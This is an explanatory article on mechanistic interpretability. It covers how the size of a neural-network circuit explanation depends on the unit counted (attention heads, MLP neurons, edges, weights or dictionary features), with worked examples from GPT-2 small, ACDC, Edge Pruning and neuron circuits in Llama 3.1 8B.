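# Counting the size of an explanation of a neural network: heads, neurons, features, edges or weights

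## What is counted when an explanation is called small or large

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Training sets a network's weights automatically, so nobody writes down how a language model makes a verb agree with its subject, and researchers have to work out the procedure afterwards. Their explanations usually list the parts of the network that produce a behaviour and how those parts are connected. The length of the list is itself a result. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) write in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that smaller explanations are, by common convention, considered easier to interpret.

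Different explanations list different kinds of components. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) attributes the language model GPT-2 small's ability to complete a certain kind of sentence to 26 attention heads. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces subject–verb agreement in another model, pythia-1b, to 18 neurons and one attention head. Comparing the totals, 26 and 19, doesn't show which explanation is smaller, because a head and a neuron differ greatly in size.

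### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It is tiny by today's standards, but researchers have studied it so heavily that it makes the natural worked example. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 small has 768 entries. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum that the network keeps at every token position. Twelve layers follow. Each adds to the sum twice, first from its attention heads and then from its MLP block (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

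$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector. A last matrix turns the final sum into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit makes a token a more probable next word. Because every output enters as a separate term in a sum, a researcher can swap out one term at a time and watch what happens downstream.

Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions. In each head, three matrices (query, key and value) each project the 768 entries of the stream down to 64. The match between queries and keys determines how much each position contributes, and a fourth matrix maps the weighted mix of values back up to 768 entries. The MLP block processes each position separately. One matrix expands the 768 entries into a hidden vector of 3,072, a nonlinear function is applied to each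 entry of that vector individually, and a second matrix, the down-projection, maps the result back to 768 entries. The weights are the entries of all these matrices, and they stay fixed after training. The activations are the vectors that pass through the network, and they change with the input.

### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of the network's parts, and sometimes of the connections between them, that researchers think is responsible for a given behaviour. They test this by ablation, replacing the activations of the parts outside the circuit with uninformative values and checking whether the behaviour persists.

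Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification, in which a model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Their score was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averages 3.56 for the intact model. They tested the circuit with mean ablation, replacing the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. The average keeps what those sentences share (a name comes next) and removes what varies (which name). Setting activations to zero is simpler, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may rely on the usual average as a kind of constant. With mean ablation, the circuit kept 87% of the score, or about 3.1.

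Faithfulness is that share: how much of the full model's performance on the task remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The more recent formula, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, both use, also subtracts a baseline:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

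Here $m(C)$ is the score with only the circuit $C$ intact, $m(M)$ is the score of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every part ablated. The two versions agree when the fully ablated model assigns the answers equal probability. A related measure, completeness, tests whether the behaviour disappears when the circuit is ablated.

A circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on how the ablation is done. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices involved in any such test, including which kind of part to ablate, what value to replace it with and at which token positions. They then retested the 26-head circuit under several combinations. Scores were substantially higher when they ablated connections rather than whole heads, and higher when they spared the token positions that the circuit specifies than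 when they ablated at every position. With connections ablated and those positions spared, the median was well over 100%.

The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct, and therefore how large it is, even for the same program in the same network. Miller and colleagues show this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so the answer can be checked. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the circuit can leave the connection out, but replacing it with zero removes the position information, so the circuit has to include it.

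### Reading a size off a curve

Faithfulness is defined so that the empty circuit scores 0 and the whole network scores 1. Researchers commonly choose one of the many circuits in between by giving every part an importance score and keeping the parts above a threshold. A circuit of 50 parts at 60% faithfulness and another of 400 parts at 95% may be two points on the same curve of faithfulness against size. A circuit's size therefore describes how compact the computation is only when it is reported with the circuit's faithfulness and the ablation used to measure it.

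For this reason, several groups now report results across a range of circuit sizes. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) plots faithfulness as the threshold varies. Mueller and colleagues build circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections up to all of them, and score each method by both the area under the faithfulness curve and the area between that curve and the line at 1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives its tables at a single size, 5% of connections, and adds plots across sizes.

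The curve need not rise steadily. Wang and colleagues found heads that lower the logit of the correct name, and a circuit without them can score better than the full model. This is why there are two areas. The first rewards a method for finding parts that help performance, and the second penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour, in either direction.

### Minimal and smallest

Even when faithfulness is fixed, "minimal" has two meanings, which the literature does not always distinguish. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) defines a circuit as the minimal subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour, which suggests the smallest such subgraph. Researchers usually test a weaker property, which some authors call sparsity. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), they often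 ablate components of the circuit at random and check that the behaviour changes. This test can show that every component contributes to the behaviour, but it cannot rule out a smaller circuit made of different components.

Hadad and colleagues have a toy example in which the two come apart. It uses XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so that anything XORed with itself gives 0. The network takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and has six nodes:

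- $v_1 = x_2$
- $v_2 = v_3 = x_1$
- $v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2$
- $v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$

The output is the XOR of all six, which reduces to $x_2$ because the duplicates cancel. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ computes $x_1 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_2$, which is also $x_2$, so it is perfectly faithful. It fails if either node is removed, yet $v_1$ alone computes the same output with half as many nodes.

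A circuit can also be minimal in a weaker sense. Removing any single node from $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ breaks the circuit, but $v_2$ and $v_3$ can be removed together. Many discovery methods prune one part at a time, so they can miss smaller circuits of this kind. In the toy network, such a search can remove $v_6$, find that no other single removal works, and stop at five nodes even though one is enough. A published circuit size is therefore best read as an upper bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit.

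Real networks have similar redundancy. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output only when the heads that normally do so are ablated. They call these backup heads.

### The units

The coarsest unit in common use is the component, which is either one attention head or one whole MLP block. Some counts include only one of the two kinds. Wang and colleagues, for example, count 26 components, all of them heads. Their experiments left the MLP blocks running, although the model could no longer do the task when they removed all the MLP blocks after the first.

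A neuron is one entry of an MLP block's hidden vector, after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. Its incoming weights determine when it becomes active, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. An output coordinate is one entry of the vector that a component writes to the stream. In GPT-2 small, an MLP block has 3,072 neurons and 768 output coordinates, and each coordinate mixes contributions from all the neurons.

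A dictionary feature is part of a second, simpler model, not the original network. Researchers train this model to approximate the network's activations, or the computation of an MLP block, as a sum of a few elements from a large learned list. Each element is a feature, and the researchers choose the list's length.

Connections come at two scales. A component edge carries one component's output to another component's input. Since every component adds to the same running sum, each one has such an edge to every component in later layers. A weight edge is one nonzero entry of a weight matrix. The last unit, the subcomponent, is a rank-one matrix, the outer product of two vectors, that adds up with other subcomponents to give the full weight matrix. One subcomponent can contribute to every entry of the matrix, although two vectors are enough to specify it.

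Two of these words vary in meaning across papers. "Edge" may mean either kind of connection. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for a single dimension of any hidden vector, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it, which includes dimensions of output vectors and the residual stream. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, hold that the word has no meaning for those vectors.

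Their reason is the idea of a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out. The nonlinearity in an MLP block acts on each of the 3,072 hidden entries separately, so rotating the hidden vector before that step changes what the block computes. Barez and colleagues contrast this with the residual stream, which has no such operation. One can rotate the stream's coordinates and adjust the matrices on either side to compensate without changing the computation, so its third coordinate is no more natural an object than any other direction.

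A privileged basis allows a neuron to represent a single concept but does not guarantee it. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions. If so, neurons would be the wrong units to list, which is much of the reason for using learned dictionaries. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

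### An inventory of GPT-2 small

Twelve layers of 12 heads make 144 heads. There are 12 MLP blocks with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 neurons.

Component edges take more work, because their number depends on how one draws the graph. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, draw a node for each head, each MLP block, the input and the output. A head receives three edges from every earlier node, one each for its query, key and value, and the other nodes receive one. The total is 32,491:

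- 28,512 edges from head to head (66 pairs of layers, 144 pairs of heads in each, three edges per pair);
- 3,744 between heads and either MLP blocks or the input;
- 78 among the MLP blocks and the input;
- 157 into the output.

Other conventions give different totals for the same network. Without the split into query, key and value, the graph has 11,611 edges. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) keeps only the heads, which leaves 28,512 edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every node a separate copy at each token position, and its graph averages about 593,000 edges on one set of indirect-object sentences. A circuit with "5% of the edges" would have about 580 edges in the smallest of these graphs and nearly 30,000 in the largest.

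Token positions change the other counts as well. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two positions as two nodes. Wang and colleagues correctly describe their 26 heads as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, but they are also 18% of the model's 144 heads.

A circuit's edge count also depends on how the circuit is transcribed into edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) writes a previously published circuit, for completing a date range with a later year, as 262 edges. In the published circuit, early layers fed the queries of certain heads. Edges of that kind would have made up more than half the total, so the count includes only those from the early MLP blocks.

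The number of weights in each unit follows from the matrix sizes. A head has four matrices of 768 by 64, a neuron has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, and an MLP block has 3,072 neurons. The table omits biases and the embedding matrices.

| Unit | Number in GPT-2 small | Weights in each |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block | 12 | 4,718,592 |
| Attention head | 144 | 196,608 |
| Neuron | 36,864 | 1,536 |
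| Component edge (query, key and value separate) | 32,491 | none of its own |
| Single weight | 84,934,656 | 1 |

Dictionary features and subcomponents have no row, since their number depends on how researchers carry out the decomposition.

At these dimensions, a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head would have 27,648 weights in its neurons and about seven times as many in its head. An MLP block has as many weights as 24 heads or 3,072 neurons. A block, a head and a neuron each count as one part of a circuit, so one part can have thousands of times as many weights as another.

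## Counting attention heads, MLP blocks and the edges between them

The strongest argument for counting heads and MLP blocks is that they are parts of the network itself, and researchers don't have to train a second, approximate model to find them. GPT-2 small has only 156 of them, so a researcher can ablate each one in turn. Heads also have attention patterns that show which tokens they draw on, which often suggests what the head does.

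### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues began with a three-step procedure that would solve their task: find the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. They then worked backwards from the model's output, looking for heads that carry out these steps.

Their main tool was path patching. Ablating a head changes everything downstream of it, so a lower score doesn't show whether the head acts on the output directly or by way of other heads. Path patching separates the two:

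1. Run the model on an ordinary sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and store the activations.
2. Run the ordinary sentence again, but substitute the head's output from the altered copy along the direct paths to one chosen target. A path through MLP blocks counts as direct, while a path through another head does not.
3. Recompute everything after the target and measure how far the logit difference falls.

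Three heads stood out when the logits were the target: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head, both numbered from zero). At the end of the sentence, they place an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name. To test whether they copy what they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors for various names through each head's value and output matrices and converted the results to logits. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers, made the heads' queries the next target, and continued back towards the input. This gave 26 heads in seven classes.

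| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token | 9 | Detect that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are ablated |

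Wang and colleagues used these roles to make a prediction. If the model finds the answer by looking for the repeated name, repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence about Mary between the two clauses, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

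The count of 26 heads is less certain than the roles assigned to them. Wang and colleagues also tested a 13-head circuit that leaves out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few others. On faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit is better, since its logit difference is within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, while the 26-head circuit's is off by 0.46.

The argument for counting 26 heads is completeness. Wang and colleagues require that removing any set of heads from the circuit should have about the same effect as removing that set from the whole model. The 13-head circuit fails this test when they remove the name movers, because the whole model still has its backups. The 26-head circuit passes when they remove random sets or whole classes of heads. But it is incomplete too, because when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the circuit and the model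 differed by as much as 3.09. The smaller circuit did about equally badly in that search.

The 26 heads contain about 5.1 million weights, the same number as 3,328 neurons, and the MLP blocks left running contain another 57 million. Twenty-six is a small count only if each head is treated as one unit. The argument for doing so is that one phrase can describe what each head does. The evidence for this is good for the name movers but weaker for the S-inhibition heads, whose attention patterns Wang and colleagues say they do not understand.

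### Why some researchers count edges

A list of heads leaves out how they are connected, and a head may matter to a behaviour through only one of its inputs or outputs. For instance, the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers through the name movers' queries.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) measures such a difference. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. Attention heads carry the starting year to late MLP blocks, which make the larger numbers more likely. When the researchers replaced the input to the heads' values with activations from a prompt whose year ends in 01, the circuit stopped working entirely. Doing the same to the queries and keys reduced its performance by 15%. A list of the circuit's heads would not show which of these inputs mattered more.

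Žukowska et al. (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, make the same criticism of earlier circuits in image models, which list parts without modelling the connections between them. They extend edge-based search to vision transformers.

Specifying edges also makes a claim more specific, and so easier to disprove. One published circuit explains how a small attention-only transformer completes the documentation of a Python function. Its discoverers specified eight heads and suggested which connections mattered, but had no software for testing single connections. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that test. Keeping every connection among the eight heads gives 464 of the model's 1,377 edges, and keeping only the suggested ones gives 37. The full model favours the correct variable name by 0.48 logits on average, whereas the 464-edge circuit favours a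 wrong name by 0.62 and the 37-edge circuit does so by 1.6. An automated search found a 258-edge circuit that favours the correct name by 0.58, so the hand-made circuit had left out connections that the task requires.

### Automated circuit discovery

The search in that paper is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), and it automates the backward tracing that researchers had been doing by hand. Its user supplies a graph of the model, a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt and a threshold $\tau$. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

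1. Start with the whole graph as the circuit, and go through the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Remove the edge provisionally by replacing what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further the circuit's predictions have moved from the full model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
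4. If the divergence has grown by less than $\tau$, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were among the 262 edges of the circuit researchers had already traced by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

The method tests each edge with earlier deletions in place, so the order of the nodes can affect the result. It also tends to miss parts that work against the behaviour. On the indirect-object task, one run recovered nine heads, all among the 26 found by the original study, but no negative name movers. These appeared only at a much lower threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that also contained heads the original study had not found. The search is also slow, because it runs the model separately for every edge.

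Edge attribution patching avoids those runs by estimating every edge's effect at once. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, the estimate is

$$(\tilde{y}_u - y_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v},$$

where $y_u$ and $\tilde{y}_u$ are the output of $u$ on the clean and the corrupted prompt, $x_v$ is the input to $v$, and $m$ is the score. The gradient gives the change in the score for a tiny change in the input, and the estimate assumes that the same rate holds all the way to the corrupted value. Researchers then keep the edges with the highest scores.

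Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, turned the search into a training problem. They freeze the model's weights and give each edge a mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, so that component $i$ computes

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j<i} z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\Big).$$

A mask of 1 passes on the clean output of component $j$, a mask of 0 passes on the corrupted output, and values in between blend the two. The program must store every component's output separately because each component receives its own mixture. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the circuit's predictions close to the model's, while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. A second set of masks can switch off whole nodes. Without this second set, training had trouble reaching very small circuits. At the end, the program rounds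 every mask to 0 or 1.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on indirect-object sentences from 30 templates. Each method removed 96.6% of the edges in GPT-2 small. A lower divergence means a more faithful circuit.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
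| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning could also match the faithfulness of an ACDC circuit with roughly 400 edges (1.2% of the graph), compared with ACDC's 1,000 (3.2%). Both circuits describe the same behaviour in the same model, so the extra edges came from ACDC's search method, not from the model's computation.

The team then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times larger, on the task of evaluating expressions such as "(True and False) or True". A circuit of 1,041 edges out of 3.87 million scored 79.25%, against 82% for the full model. A circuit with under 0.04% of a model's edges can still be too large for anyone to read, and the team managed to interpret only a small region of a circuit found with a different prompt. In that region, two heads seem to work together on the value of a subexpression.

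### What has replaced these searches

ACDC and the original form of Edge Pruning are no longer the leading methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes automated discovery as scoring candidate edges, selecting a sparse subgraph and testing its faithfulness across a range of thresholds or objectives. The scores usually come from an improved form of attribution that uses integrated gradients, averaging the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean prompt. When Mueller and colleagues compared methods on their benchmark, attribution and mask optimisation (which includes Edge Pruning) did best.

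*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition held on that benchmark. One team used attribution scores as starting values for Edge Pruning's masks and averaged the results with those of three attribution methods. Another resampled the training data and dropped edges whose scores changed sign between samples. There is little room for improvement on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where the area between the faithfulness curve and perfect faithfulness is 0.02 for the best entries, 0.03 for plain edge attribution and 0.75 for random circuits. On difficult science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the best listed result is 0.18.

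*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) uses no cut-off. Its "soft circuits" assign every edge a number, the change in performance when that edge alone is ablated, and it compares two circuits by how similarly they rank the edges. This avoids an arbitrary threshold, but a soft circuit has no size, so it cannot support a claim that an explanation is small.

ACDC's graph has stayed in use longer than its search method. According to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), the graph became the standard representation in later work on circuit discovery.

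### One circuit in three graphs

The ACDC experiments include a transformer with few enough edges to count by hand. It has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. If each head is one node, the graph has 97 edges: 64 from first-layer heads to second-layer heads, 16 from the input to the heads, 16 from the heads to the output, and one from the input straight to the output. Giving each head separate query, key and value nodes triples the number of edges into the heads, which brings the total to 257. ACDC also gives each head an output node, with edges from that head's query, key and value nodes. This adds 48 edges, for a total of 305.

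The numerator changes as well. This model can continue a repeated pattern, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". In an idealised version of the circuit, head 0.0 passes information about each token to the next position. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 use that information in their keys to find what followed "Durs" the first time, then copy it.

| Edges | Head as one node | Separate query, key and value | Output node as well |
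|---|---|---|---|
| Input to head 0.0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Head 0.0 to the keys of 1.5 and 1.6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Input to the queries and values of 1.5 and 1.6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads 1.5 and 1.6 to the output | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inside the three heads | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **Circuit** | **7** | **11** | **20** |
| **Whole graph** | **97** | **257** | **305** |
| **Share of the graph** | **7.2%** | **4.3%** | **6.6%** |

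The count nearly triples across the three columns, even though the mechanism is the same. Reporting a percentage doesn't solve this, because the share falls and then rises again. The finer graphs do contain more information, because only they can show that head 0.0 acts through the keys.

The edge count for GPT-2 small also depends on how the graph is defined. The graph with separate queries, keys and values has 32,491 edges, and output nodes add 432 more, which gives the 32,923 in ACDC's version. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) counts 2,041 candidate edges in the same model. This total results if each head has its own outgoing edges but the 12 heads in a layer share one set of incoming edges.

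To write the 26-head circuit as a graph, the ACDC researchers connected every head in one class to every head in the next wherever the original diagram had an arrow between the two classes. They also added all the connections between those heads and the MLP blocks, the input and the output. The resulting graph has 1,041 edges, which is 3.2% of the edges in GPT-2 small's full graph. The CodeLlama circuit happens to have the same number of edges, but they make up only 0.03% of that model's graph.

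### What a component count hides

Critics of these units object that a head or an MLP block does not correspond to a single computation. Head 1.4 in the docstring circuit does two different jobs at two token positions, but a graph that doesn't separate positions shows it as one node. Induction heads were already known to continue repeated patterns when Wang and colleagues found them also signalling where the repeated name first appeared. Conversely, a single attention computation may be spread over several heads.

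Heads have internal structure too. *Talking Heads* (2024) splits the matrices of GPT-2's heads into separate components and measures how strongly each one connects to later heads. The strongest connection into the queries of name mover 9.9 comes from one component of head 8.3, which is not one of the 26 heads. This shows that a count of whole heads can miss a channel inside one of them, but a measurement on the weights doesn't establish that the connection matters for the indirect-object task.

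The objection is stronger for MLP blocks, which are much larger than heads. In GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit, the late MLP blocks compare the two numbers. Counting each block as one node locates the comparison but doesn't explain how the blocks compute it.

Defenders can reply that a coarse circuit may still be a correct first step. If most of the behaviour survives when the other 118 heads are ablated, a researcher looking for finer mechanisms in attention can start with the 26. Two search methods, ACDC (with zero ablation) and Edge Pruning, have also each recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers compiled from written programs, where the correct answer was known.

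This reply supports using the map as a guide to location, not to size, and even the location is only partly settled in trained models. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small with 12 random seeds. The resulting circuits were almost equal in size and faithfulness, but any two of them typically shared only 50% to 70% of the edges found in either.

Applying the same searches to smaller parts takes a lot of computation. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, which is why edge-based methods have been limited to heads and MLP blocks. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, and connecting every two neurons in different layers would take about 623 million edges.

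## Counting individual MLP neurons

Most circuit research has avoided counting individual MLP neurons, although this is the obvious next step after counting whole MLP blocks. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) and *Sparse Feature Circuits* both give the usual reason, which is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts (polysemanticity).

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues revived the case for counting neurons, in a paper that later appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They start from the privileged basis, which makes training more likely to align useful quantities with single neurons. Neurons, like heads, are also part of the model, so researchers can count them at any stage of training without fitting a new dictionary each time. Finally, a block's neurons together determine its output exactly, whereas a dictionary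 approximates it and leaves an error term that nobody can interpret.

### How the circuits were measured

The main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Each layer's MLP block has 14,336 neurons and 4,096 output coordinates, so there are 458,752 neurons and 131,072 output coordinates to choose from at every token position.

The four subject–verb agreement tasks come from the benchmark in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. In the simplest, the model should follow "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". In another, a distracting noun comes before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should follow with "have". The other two involve relative clauses. Each sentence is paired with one whose subject has the opposite number. For each task, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to rank the parts of the model and 40 held-out pairs to test the resulting circuits. The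 score $m$ is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form.

They keep the $k$ highest-ranked parts, mean-ablate the others and compute faithfulness with the baseline-corrected formula. Completeness is the same formula applied to the model with the circuit removed:

$$\mathrm{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A low completeness value is good, despite the name. Suppose the intact model scores 4.0 and the model with every neuron ablated scores 0.5. If the circuit alone scores 3.8, its faithfulness is 3.3/3.5, or 94%. If the model without the circuit scores 0.7, the circuit's completeness is 0.2/3.5, or 6%.

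These ablations affect only the kind of part being counted. In a neuron circuit, the attention heads keep running, and the formula subtracts the model's performance with every neuron held at its mean. A faithfulness of 1 therefore means that the chosen neurons account for the MLP blocks' contribution, not the whole behaviour.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with the coordinates of the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream, and with dictionary features for each of those three. The dictionaries come from Llama Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, and have eight features for every dimension of the vector they approximate. A dictionary's error term can also enter the circuit if its score is high enough, and it then counts as one node. Counting it this way favours the dictionaries, because that one node contains everything the dictionary missed at that place.

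### Hidden activations or output coordinates

Circuits made of neurons turned out to be about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. The arithmetic of the down-projection suggests why. A block's output is

$$y = \sum_j h_j\, d_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $d_j$ is the vector of its 4,096 outgoing weights. Suppose one neuron is active when the subject is plural. Keeping that neuron preserves the whole of $h_j d_j$. A researcher who counts output coordinates may need to keep most of the 4,096 entries to preserve the same vector.

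The two counts describe the same network. Because the down-projection is linear, setting every neuron to its mean gives the same output as setting every output coordinate to its mean. Keeping all the neurons is also equivalent to keeping all the output coordinates. The two curves of faithfulness against size therefore start and finish at the same scores and differ only in how quickly they rise, so the 100-fold reduction comes entirely from the choice of whether to count neurons or output coordinates.

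Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the gap. They show that importance scores are more spread out for neurons than for output coordinates, with more extreme values, so the top few neurons account for more of the total. The most important neurons are also spread fairly evenly across the layers, while the most important output coordinates are mostly in the last two. These statistics explain why a short list of neurons is enough, but they don't establish that the nonlinearity is the cause.

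The result changes how to read the earlier finding that feature circuits were far smaller than neuron circuits, because the "neurons" in that comparison were output coordinates.

### Integrated gradients and relevance patching

Even with the better coordinates, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of dictionary features. At this stage, Arora and colleagues were ranking the parts by integrated gradients. The version they used leaves the prompt alone and moves one activation $v$ in steps from its value on the partner sentence, $v(x')$, to its value on the original sentence, $v(x)$:

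$$\mathrm{IG}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v(x') + \frac{i}{n}\Delta v}, \qquad \Delta v = v(x) - v(x')$$

With $n = 10$, this takes ten backward passes through the network. (A backward pass is the computation that produces gradients.)

Relevance patching needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapted it from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that divides a network's output among its inputs layer by layer so that the total stays constant. Arora and colleagues developed the method at about the same time and applied it to single neurons. The model runs forward as usual. On the way back, the program treats some quantities as constants, which removes most of the nonlinearity:

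| Operation | Formula | Held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of the residual stream before each block | $x_i / \sqrt{\epsilon + \overline{x^2}}$ | the square root |
| SiLU, the nonlinearity in Llama's MLP blocks | $g\,\sigma(g)$ | $\sigma(g)$ |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_{qk} v_k$ | the attention weights $A_{qk}$ |

The importance of a part is then $\Delta v$ times the gradient of the score through this simplified model.

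A single SiLU shows how the rankings can diverge. At $g = -1.28$, its output is about $-0.28$ and its slope is almost zero because the curve is at its minimum. With zero as the reference value, the plain gradient attributes almost none of the output to the input. Integrated gradients with ten steps give about $-0.25$. Relevance patching holds $\sigma(g)$ at 0.22 and multiplies it by $-1.28$, which gives the full $-0.28$ in one step.

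Llama's neurons need one more correction, the "half rule", which divides the gradient by two where each neuron multiplies two values read from the residual stream, $g$ and $u$. The neuron's activation is $h = \sigma(g)\,g\,u$. With $\sigma(g)$ held constant, doubling the input doubles both $g$ and $u$, so it quadruples $h$. Multiplying the input by the gradient therefore gives $2h$, and without the half rule, credit would double every time a path went through an MLP block. Halving the gradient keeps the total constant.

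Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared relevance patching with the slow procedure it is meant to approximate, which replaces each activation in turn and reruns the model. On 100 indirect-object prompts, the correlation with the true effects for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large was 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for the plain gradient estimate. The gains were smaller for attention outputs.

With relevance patching, Arora and colleagues reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement tasks using about 200 neurons, roughly the number of dictionary features needed. The model and the coordinates were unchanged and only the ranking was new, so the larger circuits found with integrated gradients included neurons that weren't needed. Similarly, ACDC's circuits included edges that Edge Pruning could leave out.

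Better ranking probably isn't enough on its own. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested relevance patching on a small model, Pythia-70M, using the older benchmark's set-up. About 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 "neurons" accounted for only half of it. The method's advantage also seems to depend on the size of the parts. When Arora and colleagues used it to rank edges between whole heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1, on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, the average distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.08, the same as for plain edge attribution patching.

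### Other data, other models and the wiring

Relevance patching as described so far needs a paired sentence for each input, which most text lacks. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking with the original sentences alone, using zero as the reference value for every activation. Circuits made of neurons were considerably smaller than those made of any alternative, including dictionary features, and relevance patching again did better than integrated gradients. Neurons also did best when the team tested these circuits with zero ablation instead of mean ablation.

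The 100-fold gap between neurons and output coordinates also appeared in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google. Its neuron circuits came close in size to those built from dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features, and dictionary width had little effect on circuit size. Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern with a 16,000-feature dictionary.

The count rises sharply once it includes connections between neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which allow up to 500,000 edges per example, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. Their best method measures only the direct effect of one neuron on another, blocking routes through the MLPs in between. An explanation with a few hundred neurons can therefore include a very large number of edges.

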